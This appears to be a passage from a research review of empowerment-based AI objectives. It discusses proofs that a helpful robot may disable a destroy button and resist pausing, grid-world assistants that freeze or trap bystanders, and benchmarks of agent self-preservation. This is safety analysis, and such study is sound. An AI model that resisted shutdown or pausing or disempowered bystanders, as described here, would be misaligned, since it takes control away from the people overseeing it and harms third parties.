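The sum runs over every goal g the person might have, and V is the probability that they would achieve g from state s. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which favours reliable options. With ζ = 2, a choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, with four different results between them, is worth log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits. Ordinary empowerment is 1 bit in both cases.

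The robot never guesses which goal the person actually has, but it does allow for human error. It therefore wouldn't offer as many options as possible. For someone who picks the option they want from a menu of two 19 times out of 20, the best menu has 18 options. The robot would also sometimes ask for confirmation before it obeyed. If the person errs 10 per cent of the time and has a discount factor of 0.99, asking once raises their discounted chance of getting what they want from 0.891 to 0.964, and asking twice gives 0.958. (In 2025 Heitzig and Potham wrote that the robot would ask twice in such a case, but their 2026 proof gives once.)

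A test of the 2025 metric used a small grid world where a locked door stood between a simulated person and a goal unknown to the robot. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The result shows that the metric can produce helpful behaviour, but it provides little evidence about safety because the robot had no off switch to protect and no second person to harm.

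In August 2026 the same researchers published a version for many people. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive the general form of most of their formulas from axioms, such as that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises the total. Individual power I has the same form as W, with a discount for goals that take longer to reach. They combine it across people and then across time:

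P(s) = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ I(s)), summed over people,

L = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵗ 2^(−ηP(sₜ)))^ρ], summed over time.

P is everyone's power at one moment, and L is their long-term power. The robot tends to increase L without fully maximising it. Larger values of ξ, η and ρ make the robot more averse to inequality between people, to unevenness over time and to uncertainty.

The formula for P specially protects a person's last remaining choice. Suppose two people have 1 bit each and ξ = 1, the value chosen in 2025. If the robot takes away one person's bit, no gain to the other can make up for it. This protection is weaker in larger groups. With three people, the robot can justify taking one person's last bit if it gives each of the others slightly more than 2 bits. Protecting one person against gains to a million others requires ξ to be about 20.

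### Pausing and destroying the robot

Both papers predict that the robot will usually leave a pause button working but disable a button that would destroy the robot, because destroying it would permanently deprive people of its help. The 2026 paper gives a proof. One person has y bits of power with the robot's help and x bits without it, and each working button adds 1 bit. For y = 100, x = 90 and a discount factor of 0.99, Heitzig and Potham calculate that the robot will leave the pause button working if the person's chance of pausing it at each step is less than about 1 in 11.

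The proof contains a mistake that makes the robot look more willing to be paused than it is. By the definition of L, a moment in which the person has y bits should count as −2^(−ξηy), but the proof uses −y^(−ξη). With the correct expression and ξη = 1, the limit falls from 1 in 11 to about 1 in 1,000. A gap of 10 bits means the person can attain about a thousand times as many goals with the robot's help, so even a short pause is a large loss.

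Heitzig and Potham worry that a robot which considers itself very helpful may refuse to be paused, and the correction strengthens that worry. In this model, the most useful robots have the strongest reason to disable the pause button. A designer could forbid the robot to touch the button, but then safety would come from the prohibition, not the objective.

They list other unwelcome incentives. The robot might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them coordinate, or it might gain more power for itself than it gave to anyone else. They suggest that making the robot assume it may break down would discourage it from letting people become too dependent on it. They have not yet tested the 2026 objective and call for independent attempts to make the approach fail.

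### Tests with users and bystanders

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) tried a simpler form of human empowerment with real people in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. They trained a coding assistant to complete the predictable parts of a program and leave the real decisions to the programmer. Another language model estimates the probability of each piece of text that a human programmer wrote, and the training example is the longest stretch whose combined probability stays above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and the next four pieces have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the stretch ends after the third, because adding the fourth would lower the combined probability from 0.65 to 0.19.

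In a study with 18 people, 78 per cent preferred this assistant to a strong baseline. Participants accepted its suggestions 31 per cent more often, and it made 38 per cent fewer suggestions. This is good evidence that the method is useful, but users' approval isn't a reliable sign that a system protects their control. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users sometimes rate potentially disempowering conversations favourably. It warns that if preference data mostly capture immediate satisfaction, ordinary training on them may not reliably reduce disempowerment, and it suggests adding empowerment as a separate training signal.

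An assistant can also empower its user at someone else's expense. A manager's scheduling assistant, for example, might keep reserving the only good meeting room. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, define a bystander's disempowerment as

D = J(reference) − J(trained),

where J is the bystander's effective empowerment, discounted and added up over an episode. The first term is for an assistant that acts at random, and the second is for the trained assistant.

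The experiment used 400 generated layouts of a 5-by-5 grid with walls and movable boxes, 100 for each of four levels of assistant ability. The user and the bystander each headed for their own goals. One type of assistant maximised the user's empowerment over three moves, while another inferred the user's goal and helped the user reach it. The table shows how often each type disempowered the bystander.

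| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants that could only push boxes stopped on the bystander's goal and stayed there. Others built a narrow passage and stood in it. The assistants that inferred goals froze the bystander whenever it tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that the empowerment maximisers froze the bystander less often because their calculation of the user's empowerment already allowed for the bystander's movements, which it treated as random.

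The percentages are hard to interpret on their own. Any loss counts as disempowerment, however small, so an assistant that affected bystanders by chance might score about 50 per cent. Only the 96 per cent figure is far above that. The result also depends on the reference. In one layout a box trapped the bystander in a corner and the trained assistant left it there. This counts as disempowerment because a random assistant would sometimes have moved the box, but it wouldn't count if the reference were an assistant that did nothing. The comparison between the two objectives is more informative, and it favours empowerment when the assistant is most capable.

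As a remedy, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it on 110 other layouts. An assistant serving only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them, and in those 106 the joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of cases and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander reached its goals more often, but the user did so less often. Somebody has to decide how much each person's empowerment should count, and with many bystanders the assistant would need to know what each can do.

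### What ergodic exploration promises

Berrueta and colleagues proved that a maximum diffusion agent can learn as much from one long run as from many restarts if it can't get irreversibly stuck. The proof concerns reliable learning and doesn't show that the agent will avoid harmful states. In fact, ergodic exploration guarantees visits to every region the agent can reach. If a robot spreads its time evenly over a floor and 1 per cent of that floor is a flower bed, it will spend about 1,000 of its first 100,000 steps on the flowers. A finite penalty makes such visits rarer but doesn't stop them.

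A robot's motion can also be reversible when its effects are not. After the robot knocks over a vase, it can still return to every room, so a model will look ergodic if it records only the robot's position, but not if it also records the state of the vase.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, argue that much of reinforcement learning has assumed away danger by assuming ergodicity, under which an agent can recover from any mistake. They study agents that are guaranteed to end up acting optimally in every computable environment. If no course of action yields near-maximal reward forever, such an agent must keep trying everything, and anything that stays within its reach eventually happens. It therefore eventually destroys itself, unless it first becomes unable to, which they count as incapacitation. With a 1 in 1,000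 risk of destruction on each try, it has less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving 5,000 tries. The guarantee of optimality doesn't protect it, because an agent in a trap counts as optimal if it does as well as anything could from inside the trap.

An alternative agent, Mentee, lets a mentor do the exploring. The more information Mentee expects to gain, the more likely it is to hand over control. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor and defers less and less. In a simple environment with irreversible mistakes, it outperformed both its mentor and the existing asymptotically optimal agents. Mentee's curiosity determines when it asks for help, so the exploration is about as safe as the mentor.

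### Evidence that could support a safety claim

Some recent papers test for the relevant behaviour directly. *SurvAIval* (2026) defines self-preservation as anything an agent does to stop, postpone or undo a decision to shut down, replace, restrict or retrain it. The test varies eight pressures, such as whether deletion is permanent and whether anyone reviews the agent's actions. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) includes a curiosity test in which models choose whether to explore unknown content when doing so reduces safety. The score is the proportion of times they choose to explore.

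To support a claim about a particular objective, researchers would need to run such tests on otherwise identical agents trained with and without it. They should also test situations where the objective conflicts with safety. An agent that maximises its own empowerment should face a switch that lowers its score. An agent that protects human power should have a pause button that people actually use, on a machine they increasingly depend on, and the researchers should also measure bystanders' losses. For curiosity and maximum diffusion, the test world should contain irreversible harms that the agent has to avoid without trying them first.

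After five runs without a failure, as in the key-and-door test, the failure rate could still be as high as 45 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent takes about 300 runs without a failure, and even then the result holds only for situations like those tested and for agents no more capable than those tested.
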